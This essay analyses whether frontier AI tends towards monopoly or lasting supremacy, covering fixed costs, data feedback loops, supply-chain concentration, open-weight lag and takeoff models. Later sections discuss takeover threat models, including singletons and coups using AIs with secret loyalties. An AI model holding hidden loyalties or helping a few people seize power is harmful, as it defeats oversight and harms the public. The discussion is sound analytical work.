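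The history of the personal computer supports each of them in part. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, compares today's AI to the mainframe, a large shared computer that personal machines later supplemented and often replaced. He expects AI to move onto personal devices in the same way and thinks the resulting variety will make society more resilient, because investment firms that all used the same model might all make the same mistake at once. But in Ahn's version, companies still train the core models centrally, and only the fine-tuning and personal data stay on the device. A billion personal AIs could therefore share one origin and its faults. The PC also gave individuals their own computers, but for many years nearly all of those computers ran Microsoft's Windows.

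How much the growing gap between personal AIs and the best ones matters depends on what people use AI for. Kelly argues that just as households are happy once they have a gigabit connection, people will eventually have a local AI that is good enough for 99 per cent of what they need. This is persuasive for drafting letters or planning a holiday, where someone else's better AI doesn't make yours less useful, but not for uses where people compete. A bank with an AI that could stop every hacker in 2026 would not be safe using it in 2036 if hackers had the AI of 2036. Kelly concedes that a personal AI in ten years would match only today's best, and that companies may keep their strongest models for themselves. In that case, a billion people could own their AIs and still lose to the few organisations with the largest data centres when they compete.

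## Whether AI markets tend towards one supplier

The number of organisations that end up with the largest data centres depends partly on what it costs to compete with them. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one supplier can serve it at lower total cost than two or more could. In such a market, that supplier's rivals may fail even though it breaks no rules. Water supply is the standard example, because laying a second set of pipes under the same street doubles the digging and brings nobody more water.

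In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable AI models to have "a tendency towards natural monopoly". OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of every other model, but a year later sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4. In the revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) hardly changed their account of the costs, but they described fierce competition and said only that economies of scale might lead to more concentration in future.

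The argument that AI markets tend towards one supplier has three premises. Training a leading model is expensive no matter how few people use it. Using a model produces data that improves it, which attracts more users. And whoever owns a scarce input, such as chips, can control the companies that need it.

### Paying for the same thing twice

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into pre-training a general model, fine-tuning it for particular uses, and running it to answer each request. Pre-training costs the same however many people use the model, and each answer costs little by comparison.

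Suppose, as an invented example, that staying at the frontier costs a company $10 billion a year, that serving each user costs another $20, and that there are a billion users. One company could serve them all for $30 each. Two equal companies would each have to pay the $10 billion, so the average cost per user would be $40, and with five it would be $70. The average is $20 plus $10 for every company in the market.

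A small newcomer would have a much higher cost per user than average. With 100 million users, it would spend $120 on each, while an incumbent with the other 900 million would spend about $31. The incumbent could charge $35 and make a profit, but the newcomer would lose $85 on every user if it matched that price.

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it at a lower total cost than two could. Economists write this as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. For example, the condition is met if one company would spend $30 billion to supply the whole market and two would spend $20 billion each to supply it between them. AI also has economies of scope, because the same model can edit a letter, plan a holiday and check a program for errors. A developer can spread one fixed cost over many industries, which a railway company cannot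 do with its track.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They cite a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion for answering ChatGPT's users, and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, a second company would raise the cost of serving the same users from $6 billion to $7 billion. One company would still be cheaper, so the market would meet the formal condition for a natural monopoly, but a rival with a slightly better service could easily make up the difference.

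The $1 billion estimate of fixed costs is probably too low, because it covers only training. Researchers' salaries and failed experiments also cost the same however many customers a company has. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a company has to repeat the research every year to stay at the frontier, the research is a fixed cost too. If fixed costs were $10 billion and the other figures stayed the same, OpenAI would have lost $2 billion, and a rival with half its business would have lost $6 billion.

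Fixed costs have also grown quickly. According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They put the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023, at $130 million. At that rate of growth, a single model would cost about $350 billion in 2030. Fixed costs could stay small relative to the market only if revenue also tripled every year. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth in spending to slow eventually, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy for ever. If revenue growth slows first, fewer and fewer companies will be able to pay for frontier models, and this is the most plausible way for fixed costs to leave the market with one supplier.

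### What else a natural monopoly needs

Airlines and power stations also have high fixed costs, yet both industries support competition, partly because capacity runs out. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once it is full, a second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could. This only partly fits AI. A data centre fills up too, but a company that builds another can copy its existing model onto it, whereas a newcomer must also train a model. Limited capacity helps rivals mainly when the leader can't get enough chips or electricity to serve everyone.

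Customers must also regard the products as interchangeable. In the example, a second company adds $10 to the average cost per user. If people value having a choice at more than that, perhaps because one model writes better code and the other better Hindi, both companies can survive. For five companies to survive, the wider choice would have to be worth more than $40 per user.

The evidence on whether AI markets tend towards one supplier is mixed. Korinek and Vipra used ratings from LMSYS, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request. In November 2024 the top-rated model had about a 55 per cent chance of beating the second and a 58 per cent chance of beating the fourth. They concluded that the models were close substitutes, but an average over all requests can hide differences in what each model does well.

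Close substitutes lead to price wars. If two companies offered the same service and competition drove the price down to $20, neither would recover its $10 billion, and that prospect might deter the second company from entering. Something like this price war has happened, though the companies entered anyway. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Goldstein and Salib treat falling prices as evidence against monopoly. Falling prices do show rivalry, but prices would also fall at the start of a shake-out, while investors covered the losses until some of them gave up.

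### Models that age quickly

Goldstein and Salib rely most on the fact that an AI model loses much of its value within a year or two, whereas a railway built in 1850 was still useful in 1880. They cite the trend behind Kelly's case for personal AI, in which the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen as fast, they argue, a competitor could have waited a few years and built a parallel line for very little.

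In the example, a company that waited two years could match the $10 billion model for $1.25 billion. With only 100 million users, its cost would be $32.50 per user, close to the $30 at which one company could serve everybody. The leader could then charge monopoly prices only for what the newest model could do that the older one couldn't.

Goldstein and Salib go further and say that a model as good as the best one is cheap to train six months later. Halving the cost every eight months is too slow for that, because it would reduce the cost by only about 40 per cent in six months. The follower would also need to save money in other ways, such as by learning from the leader's success which methods work. These savings can be large. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model,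 for just over $5 million. At the eight-month rate, matching GPT-4 would still have cost about $16 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model, but point out that anyone can now use the results of that research.

A company that publishes its model's weights removes the cost of training for everyone else. Any firm with enough computers can then offer the model for roughly the $20 it costs to serve each user. Somebody still has to pay for the training, however. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and a company that sells access to its models has less reason to be so generous. (How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones matters more for whether a lead can last.)

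The rapid ageing of models also burdens small companies. A company can reach the frontier without matching everything the leader has ever spent, but it has to keep spending to stay there. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In one of their simulations, four equal companies compete until one increases its research effort by half. Within five years it has nearly the whole market, because its progress makes the other companies' models obsolete.

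Zhang and Zhang disagree with Goldstein and Salib about how much a small lead is worth. Goldstein and Salib emphasise that training has diminishing returns, so a much cheaper model can be nearly as good. Zhang and Zhang accept this for technical measures of performance but think economic value increases faster than performance, since a slightly better model may be able to finish a job that the other cannot. Both can be right about different tasks. A model that is 98 per cent as good will do for summarising a meeting, but a company looking for flaws in its own software may pay a great deal for the model that finds the last one.

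The cost argument therefore supports a market with few companies at the frontier better than a market with one. Newcomers have also entered. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had far more money and computers than OpenAI, but OpenAI overtook it. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, was among the three developers with the best-rated models within 17 months. It spent heavily to get there, so its example mainly suggests that very well-funded newcomers can catch up.

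Studies of this question go out of date quickly. Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk examined it in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation. According to Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, they drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how companies produce models and applied them to the market at the time. Goldstein and Salib note that this work came before DeepSeek's cheap models, and before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

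### Learning from users

Reinforcement learning matters most for the claim that data from users will entrench a leader. Kelly gave the same reason in 2014 for expecting two or three companies to dominate. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes the same loop of more users, more data and a better product in other digital markets, where it has helped a few companies stay dominant. In AI the loop is less direct than in a social network, which becomes more useful to you as soon as your friends join. Another person's use of ChatGPT helps you only if OpenAI learns something from it and trains a better model.

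Zhang and Zhang try to work out how strong the loop must be to leave one winner. They call a company's stock of AI capability its digital intelligence capital. Customers in their model usually choose the more capable AI but sometimes prefer another. A company with 1 per cent more capability than its rivals has about 1.9 per cent more customers. Those customers generate data, which adds to the company's capability, but old data loses value as people begin to ask about new things.

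The outcome depends on the ratio η/μ, where η is the rate at which use turns into good training data and μ is the rate at which the data goes stale. In the simulations, when the ratio is below about 1.5, a company that starts with 10 per cent more data than the other three gradually loses its advantage until all four are equal. When the ratio is higher, the advantage grows until that company has the entire market.

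The result assumes increasing returns, which Zhang and Zhang set so that doubling both computing and data multiplies the capability a company produces by about 2.5. Their model also leaves out copying, so a rival cannot train on the leader's answers or download somebody else's weights. Above all, nobody has measured the ratio. Zhang and Zhang use 1.2 as their normal case because it lies below the threshold, so their work cannot show which side of it the real market is on.

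The threshold does not follow from their mathematics either. Their formula says that equality breaks down when

(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂,

where Q is a company's use, D its stock of data and N the number of companies. The other letters stand for customers' sensitivity to capability (θ), returns to scale (γ), computing's share in production (α) and the rate at which companies that fall behind lose value (δ₂). When the stock of data is steady, D equals ηQ/μ, so the first term is always 1. Their own values make the rest of the left side about 1.58 and the right side 0.6. The formula thus predicts monopoly at any ratio, including 1.2, at which their simulated companies stay equal. It also treats δ₂ as a force that restores equality, although a penalty for falling behind should push the losers further back. The simulations illustrate how a tipping point could arise, but 1.5 is not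 a number that a regulator could use.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the loop still matters much. Until late 2024, they argue, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more text written by people. Now the main method is to build virtual environments in which a model attempts hard problems, checks its answers and learns from the ones it got right. A model can practise programming this way without customers, because a computer can test whether its programs work. Zhang and Zhang think that newer methods, including synthetic data, strengthen the loop. But computers generate synthetic data, so a company with few users can make as much as it can afford.

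Customers' data could become more valuable again. When an AI agent works for a company for several hours, the record of its work shows what the company wanted and where the agent went wrong. A developer might build good training problems from that record. But some customers forbid developers to train on their data, and the customers with the most valuable work have the most reason to forbid it.

OpenAI is the best test so far of whether data from users creates a loop that favours the largest company. ChatGPT has had the most users of any chatbot since its release, so a strong loop should have carried OpenAI steadily further ahead. Instead, other laboratories caught up with its models, and Anthropic overtook it in revenue with far fewer users. This counts against the simple version of the loop, in which the company with the most users wins. Other versions remain possible, because Anthropic's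 business customers may have supplied better data per person.

Older technologies include both leading firms that lost their position and one that kept it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, recalled that Yahoo and MySpace once looked unbeatable. Stucke and Ezrachi point to Google, which still dominated search in 2024 after Microsoft had spent billions on its rival, Bing. Search is the closer comparison to AI, because a search engine learns from what people click. But Google also paid for exclusive distribution, which a judge later banned, so its success does not show how much of an advantage learning from clicks gives on its own.

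### Owning what the others need

A company can also gain control over a market by owning an input that everyone in it needs. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when the owner uses that input to shut out rivals. The main inputs for AI are computing power, data and skilled people, and they tend to go together, since researchers like to work where computing power is available.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three partnerships that could allow this. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. According to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud companies received large shareholdings and some rights to revenue. To varying degrees, they also got a say in the developers' decisions and exclusive or preferential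 treatment. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

The cloud companies also gained access to information their competitors lacked, including financial results, customers' use of the models and some of the methods behind them. All three were building their own AI models. The staff thought such partnerships might make a cloud company more likely to restrict other developers' access to computing and make it harder for the partners to leave. They presented these as matters to watch and said the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Two commissioners partly dissented.

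An owner of a scarce input often does better by selling to everybody. Suppose a cloud company makes $1 billion a year in profit renting computers to an independent laboratory. Refusing to serve the laboratory makes sense only if it couldn't rent from someone else and the cloud company's own AI business would gain more than $1 billion a year from its absence. The chipmaker Nvidia supplied all the leading developers in 2024 and profited from the competition among them. An input monopoly of this kind takes a large share of the industry's money without reducing the number of AI companies.

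The incentive changes when the supplier has a competing model to protect, as the cloud companies do. Even so, Anthropic had two cloud partners, which gave it an alternative to each. Goldstein and Salib describe the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI as "as often conflictual as collaborative". It became less exclusive with an amendment in April 2026, which moved towards a non-exclusive licence with Microsoft as the primary partner, according to Kube-Dojo's *The Monopoly*. Input owners can also become competitors. Google designs its own AI chips, so it competes with Nvidia and depends on it less.

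### Counting the sellers

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of every seller. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. Four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single seller scores 100² = 10,000. If one company has 90 per cent of the market, the score is at least 90² = 8,100, and it is 8,200 if a single rival has the rest. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score.

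Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole supply chain, from minerals to finished models. US agencies, which use the index to judge mergers, regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
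| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Supply becomes much more concentrated as one moves from chatbots to the chips they run on and the equipment used to make those chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins the memory and the processor into a working unit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

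The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from one day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity there. OpenRouter's users have chosen a tool for switching between suppliers, so they are likely to use more suppliers than other customers do. The figure also largely leaves out the more than a billion people who use ChatGPT every week and the businesses that buy directly from a developer. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure is a snapshot of a single platform.

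Akimitsu also gives an index of about 490 for developers, but it is based on the number of models each released, so a laboratory with ten models that nobody uses would weigh more than one with a single model that everybody uses. Grouping the same releases by country gives a much higher index, which he says had passed 5,500 in 2026, though that figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040. The two countries clearly lead, though by less than the partial figures for 2026 suggest.

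The cloud figure covers revenue from all kinds of cloud computing, from hosting shopping websites to renting out thousands of AI chips. The market for the largest clusters of AI chips could well be more concentrated. Akimitsu also leaves out the squared shares of small companies that his sources don't name. This makes his scores slightly too low, but it can't explain the difference between 1,410 and 8,100.

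The definition of the market matters more. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors, arguably the most important layer, but he reports that one company supplies about 86 per cent of them, which implies a score of at least 7,396. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics processors in data centres, which implies at least 9,604. Some of the difference may be a real change over time, but the narrower market also leaves out other AI chips, such as Google's.

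Akimitsu may have found more concentration among suppliers because he drew their markets more narrowly. For example, he counts only the most advanced lithography machines but groups all frontier models together. He argues that a market should include whatever buyers can switch to, and that a chipmaker that needs extreme ultraviolet light has no alternative. This is convincing for lithography, but it also counts against his low concentration figure for models, because a customer whose task only the newest model can do has no alternative either, at least for a few months.

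Further up the supply chain, Akimitsu measures concentration by country instead of by company. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's new low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives a score of 9,804. The score would be the same even if many Chinese firms competed with one another. Concentration in one country still matters because its government can restrict supply, as China's did when it required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

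The danger with gallium is a shortage, because a higher price would hardly matter. It would raise a chip's cost only in proportion to gallium's share of that cost. If a $30,000 processor contained $1 worth of gallium (an invented figure), a tenfold price increase would add $9. Without gallium, nobody could make the parts that need it.

### Several sellers, one supplier

The HHI treats every seller as independent, but the cloud partnerships make that doubtful. At the end of 2023, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Counted separately, those three contribute 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's technology and owned a large stake in the company. Counting the two as one seller raises the total to 4,810. Neither number is quite right, because Microsoft and OpenAI competed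 for some customers and shared the profits from others.

The figures for 2026 have a similar problem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, have each invested in a leading developer whose models compete with their own. Separate indexes for cloud computing and models cannot show that the same few companies have interests in both. They also cannot show how easily a new company could enter, which is why Akimitsu warns that a company with a high share may not be able to raise prices.

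Separate HHI scores also hide shared dependence on a supplier. Suppose eight AI companies have equal market shares, which gives an HHI of 1,250. They compete hard on price and quality, and customers can switch freely among them, but all eight need processors that TSMC packages. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's work, none of them could expand, and all would eventually run short of replacement processors. Neither competition among the eight nor breaking one of them up would protect against that.

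ASML controls who can make the most advanced chips, but not how a chatbot answers. Governments also have some control over ASML. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed it to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese laboratories have nevertheless produced some of the most widely used open-weight models, partly with chips made abroad. ASML's complete monopoly on these machines has so far slowed competing AI developers without eliminating them, and most competition authorities have little say over it.

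## Whether a lead in AI could become lasting supremacy

Supremacy requires more than a monopoly, since a company that supplied every AI model in the world could still lose a court case. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described one way a lead could become supremacy. A developer builds an AI good enough to speed up AI research. That AI helps to build a better one, which speeds up research further, and the developer's small lead over its rivals widens. Eventually the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. The developer then forms a singleton by using its technology to stop anyone else from catching up.

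Whether a lead lasts depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a developer three months ahead would complete the change before its nearest rival had started. Many developers would go through the same change side by side if it took twenty years, and a three-month lead would hardly matter.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a single number measures each developer's capability, and the leader starts at 1.1 and a follower at 1.0. If both grow at the same percentage rate *r*, each one's capability at time *t* is Y(t) = Y₀eʳᵗ, where Y₀ is its starting level. Dividing the leader's level by the follower's cancels the eʳᵗ, so the ratio stays at 1.1 however long they grow.

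The ratio widens if growth accelerates as capability rises. Let growth be proportional to the square of the level, so that dY/dt = kY². Doubling a developer's capability then doubles its percentage growth rate, which might happen if AIs did the research and better AIs did it faster. The solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

With k = 1, the leader reaches 1.1/(1 − 0.99) = 110 at time 0.9 and the follower reaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a 10 per cent lead has become an elevenfold one. The last two columns of the table show a follower that can copy whatever the leader has done after a delay of 0.01.

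| Time | Leader | Follower on its own | Ratio | Follower that copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 52 | 2.1 |

In the formula, the leader reaches infinity at time 0.91. This is impossible in reality, so the equation must break down earlier, when chips, electricity or new ideas run short. The formula also assumes a particular kind of growth. If growth is proportional to Yᵖ, the ratio widens when *p* is above 1 and narrows when *p* is below 1. *p* would be below 1 if each discovery made the next one much harder to find. There is no agreed estimate of *p* for AI research.

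The lag in time, however, does not widen. The follower on its own reaches a level of 10 at time 0.9, while the leader reaches it at 0.81, and the follower reaches every other level 0.09 after the leader as well. The lag is constant under any rule in which a developer's growth depends only on its own level. But how much the leader can do in that interval changes, so a follower that is always three months behind may be in a comfortable position or a hopeless one.

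Copying caps the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, because the follower can never fall below the level the leader had one copying delay earlier. Under steady growth the cap is 2^(d/D), where *d* is the delay and *D* is the time the leader takes to double its capability. With a three-month delay, the leader can be at most about 1.19 times as capable as the follower if it doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Under accelerating growth the cap keeps rising, so copying can limit the lead only if the follower also copies faster.

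### The debate of 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both thought that AI could make growth much faster. They disagreed mainly about whether that growth would happen inside one project or across the economy.

Yudkowsky expected rapid growth in AI ability to be local, happening within a single project. He thought an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would use each improvement to find the next. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average, and runs away if it sets off slightly more. He also thought a few deep insights could produce such an AI, much as fairly small biological changes had separated humans from chimpanzees, and that one team might have those insights and not share them.

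Hanson replied that innovation usually consists of many small improvements, which firms sell to one another or copy. Farming and industry had each raised the world's growth rate many times over, yet no single farm or factory had taken over the world. He thought a mind's power came mostly from its accumulated knowledge, which one team could not easily reproduce alone. After the next change on the scale of farming or industry, he thought, the whole economy might double every few weeks or months, with many firms taking part.

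Events have favoured Hanson on how people would build AI. Language models needed billions of dollars and vast amounts of text written by other people, and several companies have stayed at similar levels of capability. Yudkowsky's forecast looks better on generality, since the same model can now draft contracts and prove theorems, whereas Hanson expected AI to gain abilities piecemeal. The real test of both forecasts would be an AI that does most of the research on its own successor, and no such AI exists yet.

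Six years later, commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even then the team would produce only a modest fraction of world output. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to seize theirs. He thought the dangerous case was a sudden jump that took most of the world by surprise.

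A lead in AI might also become lasting supremacy through gradual change. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a common version of Hanson's view, in which many projects grow together and coalitions of the weaker ones hold back the strongest. The reliance on coalitions is a weak point in that view, because the second to tenth most powerful countries could together overpower the most powerful one but seldom try, since they also distrust one another.

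### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies the accelerating equation to whole economies. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but not to add many more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, building more of them would add workers too, and a large economy might then grow by a higher percentage than a small one. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect such AI to speed up growth greatly.

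Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more or less as a unit. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, so the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks that leading in AI might bring America's share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share cannot rise eightfold from 25 per cent, but a similar rise in the ratio of its output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give it about 70 per cent. Britain, however, started with a very small share, which is easier to multiply.

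No country makes everything it needs. If America stopped trading, it would have to reproduce ASML's lithography machines before it could make more of the most advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave America's share unchanged. That seems too favorable to America, because the other countries, including the Netherlands and Taiwan, could still trade with one another.

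Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a lead in AI would last. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that answers improved as the model spent more computing on them, and this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad. The AI might teach workers in a German factory to build new kinds of robot, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made Americans richer. Britain once tried something similar, barring skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in a Derbyshire mill, memorized the designs and sailed for America in 1789.

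AI companies might eventually have no employees who could take their secrets to a rival, as Samuel Slater took British textile technology to America. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AIs had replaced human researchers, because no person would know the secrets and a foreign spy could not get a job among the AIs. This is plausible for research methods, but rivals could still buy a company's products and take them apart.

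Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It considers a bloc more likely to succeed. The United States and its allies already have over half of world output and restrict chip exports to China. If they did outgrow everyone else, the bloc would still contain dozens of governments, and a majority of them could outgrow the rest in the same way. Forethought also suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

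A single company would have a harder time. Forethought supposes that the company gains a monopoly on frontier AI, acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To exceed that in time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work, though a later note to its essay treats faster doubling as more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need nearly nine years, and governments would have to leave it alone throughout.

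### A few people with obedient AIs

The coordination that Forethought describes would be easier for a government that a few people had seized. Rulers have always needed many others to carry out their orders, but an army of AIs might obey orders that human soldiers would refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

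Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, another Forethought report from 2025. They worry about AIs trained to be loyal to one leader instead of the law, secret loyalties built into AIs that appear to serve everyone, and a few people having sole use of AI that is good at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Secret loyalties are especially dangerous when institutions share a model. If the army, the police and the ministries all used the same one, a person who had tampered with it could control all three.

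A coup of this kind would give the new rulers control of only one country. But they could then order its AI companies to stop selling abroad, which would remove the competition that makes copying hard to stop. This could make the country's lead in AI last longer.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, give some idea of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer's service, had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag for Kimi was 64 days when its weights came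 out on 4 November, and such a lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies with the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months on its index from January 2026. The gap is wider in hacking, which would matter greatly to anyone trying to disable a rival. Epoch AI's estimate from October was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found four to seven months in July, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with unpublished questions. Public tests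 may overstate open-weight models' abilities because developers can prepare for them.

None of this suggests that the lead, measured in months, is growing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important general tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

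But the equations predict a constant lag in months even when the ratio is widening, so we also need to know how fast the leaders are improving. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of task they can complete in half of attempts. For closed models that length doubled every 5.5 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At that pace, a model 93 days ahead can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long. If the doubling time ever fell to a week, the same 93 days would contain 13 doublings and the ratio would be about 10,000. Mozilla also found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind but that their task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. Extrapolating these figures would have open-weight models overtake closed ones in under a year, which is a good reason to doubt the extrapolation.

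The leading companies also face closer competition from each other than from open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon nearly level. To gain a decisive lead, one of these companies would have to pull well ahead of the other two as well as Moonshot.

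Followers have been able to copy partly because the leaders sell access. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this improperly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The same article says the delays between announcing open-weight models and releasing their weights are growing. A leader could make distillation harder by restricting access to its best models. It may also have live feedback from its users that others cannot copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback.

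Computing power could matter more in future. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this sevenfold disadvantage in computing, which suggests that ideas spread easily between countries. But once AIs do the research, the number of researchers a country has will depend on its computing power.

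### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The mathematics also depends on AI speeding up AI research, and Google DeepMind gave conflicting accounts of whether it does in the autumn of 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in research as a whole. That finding drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI was writing more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to work on about 88 per cent of the changes. The share of changes that AI agents handled entirely had risen from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September.

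These figures can be reconciled. If all changes took equal effort and AI saved no time on the 88 per cent, handing over the other 12 per cent would make the work only about 1.14 times as fast (1/0.88). AI does save time on the 88 per cent too, but people at DeepMind still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed, and faster typing does little to speed up that work.

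DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This speed-up of about 30 per cent is what the early stage of a self-reinforcing process might look like, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

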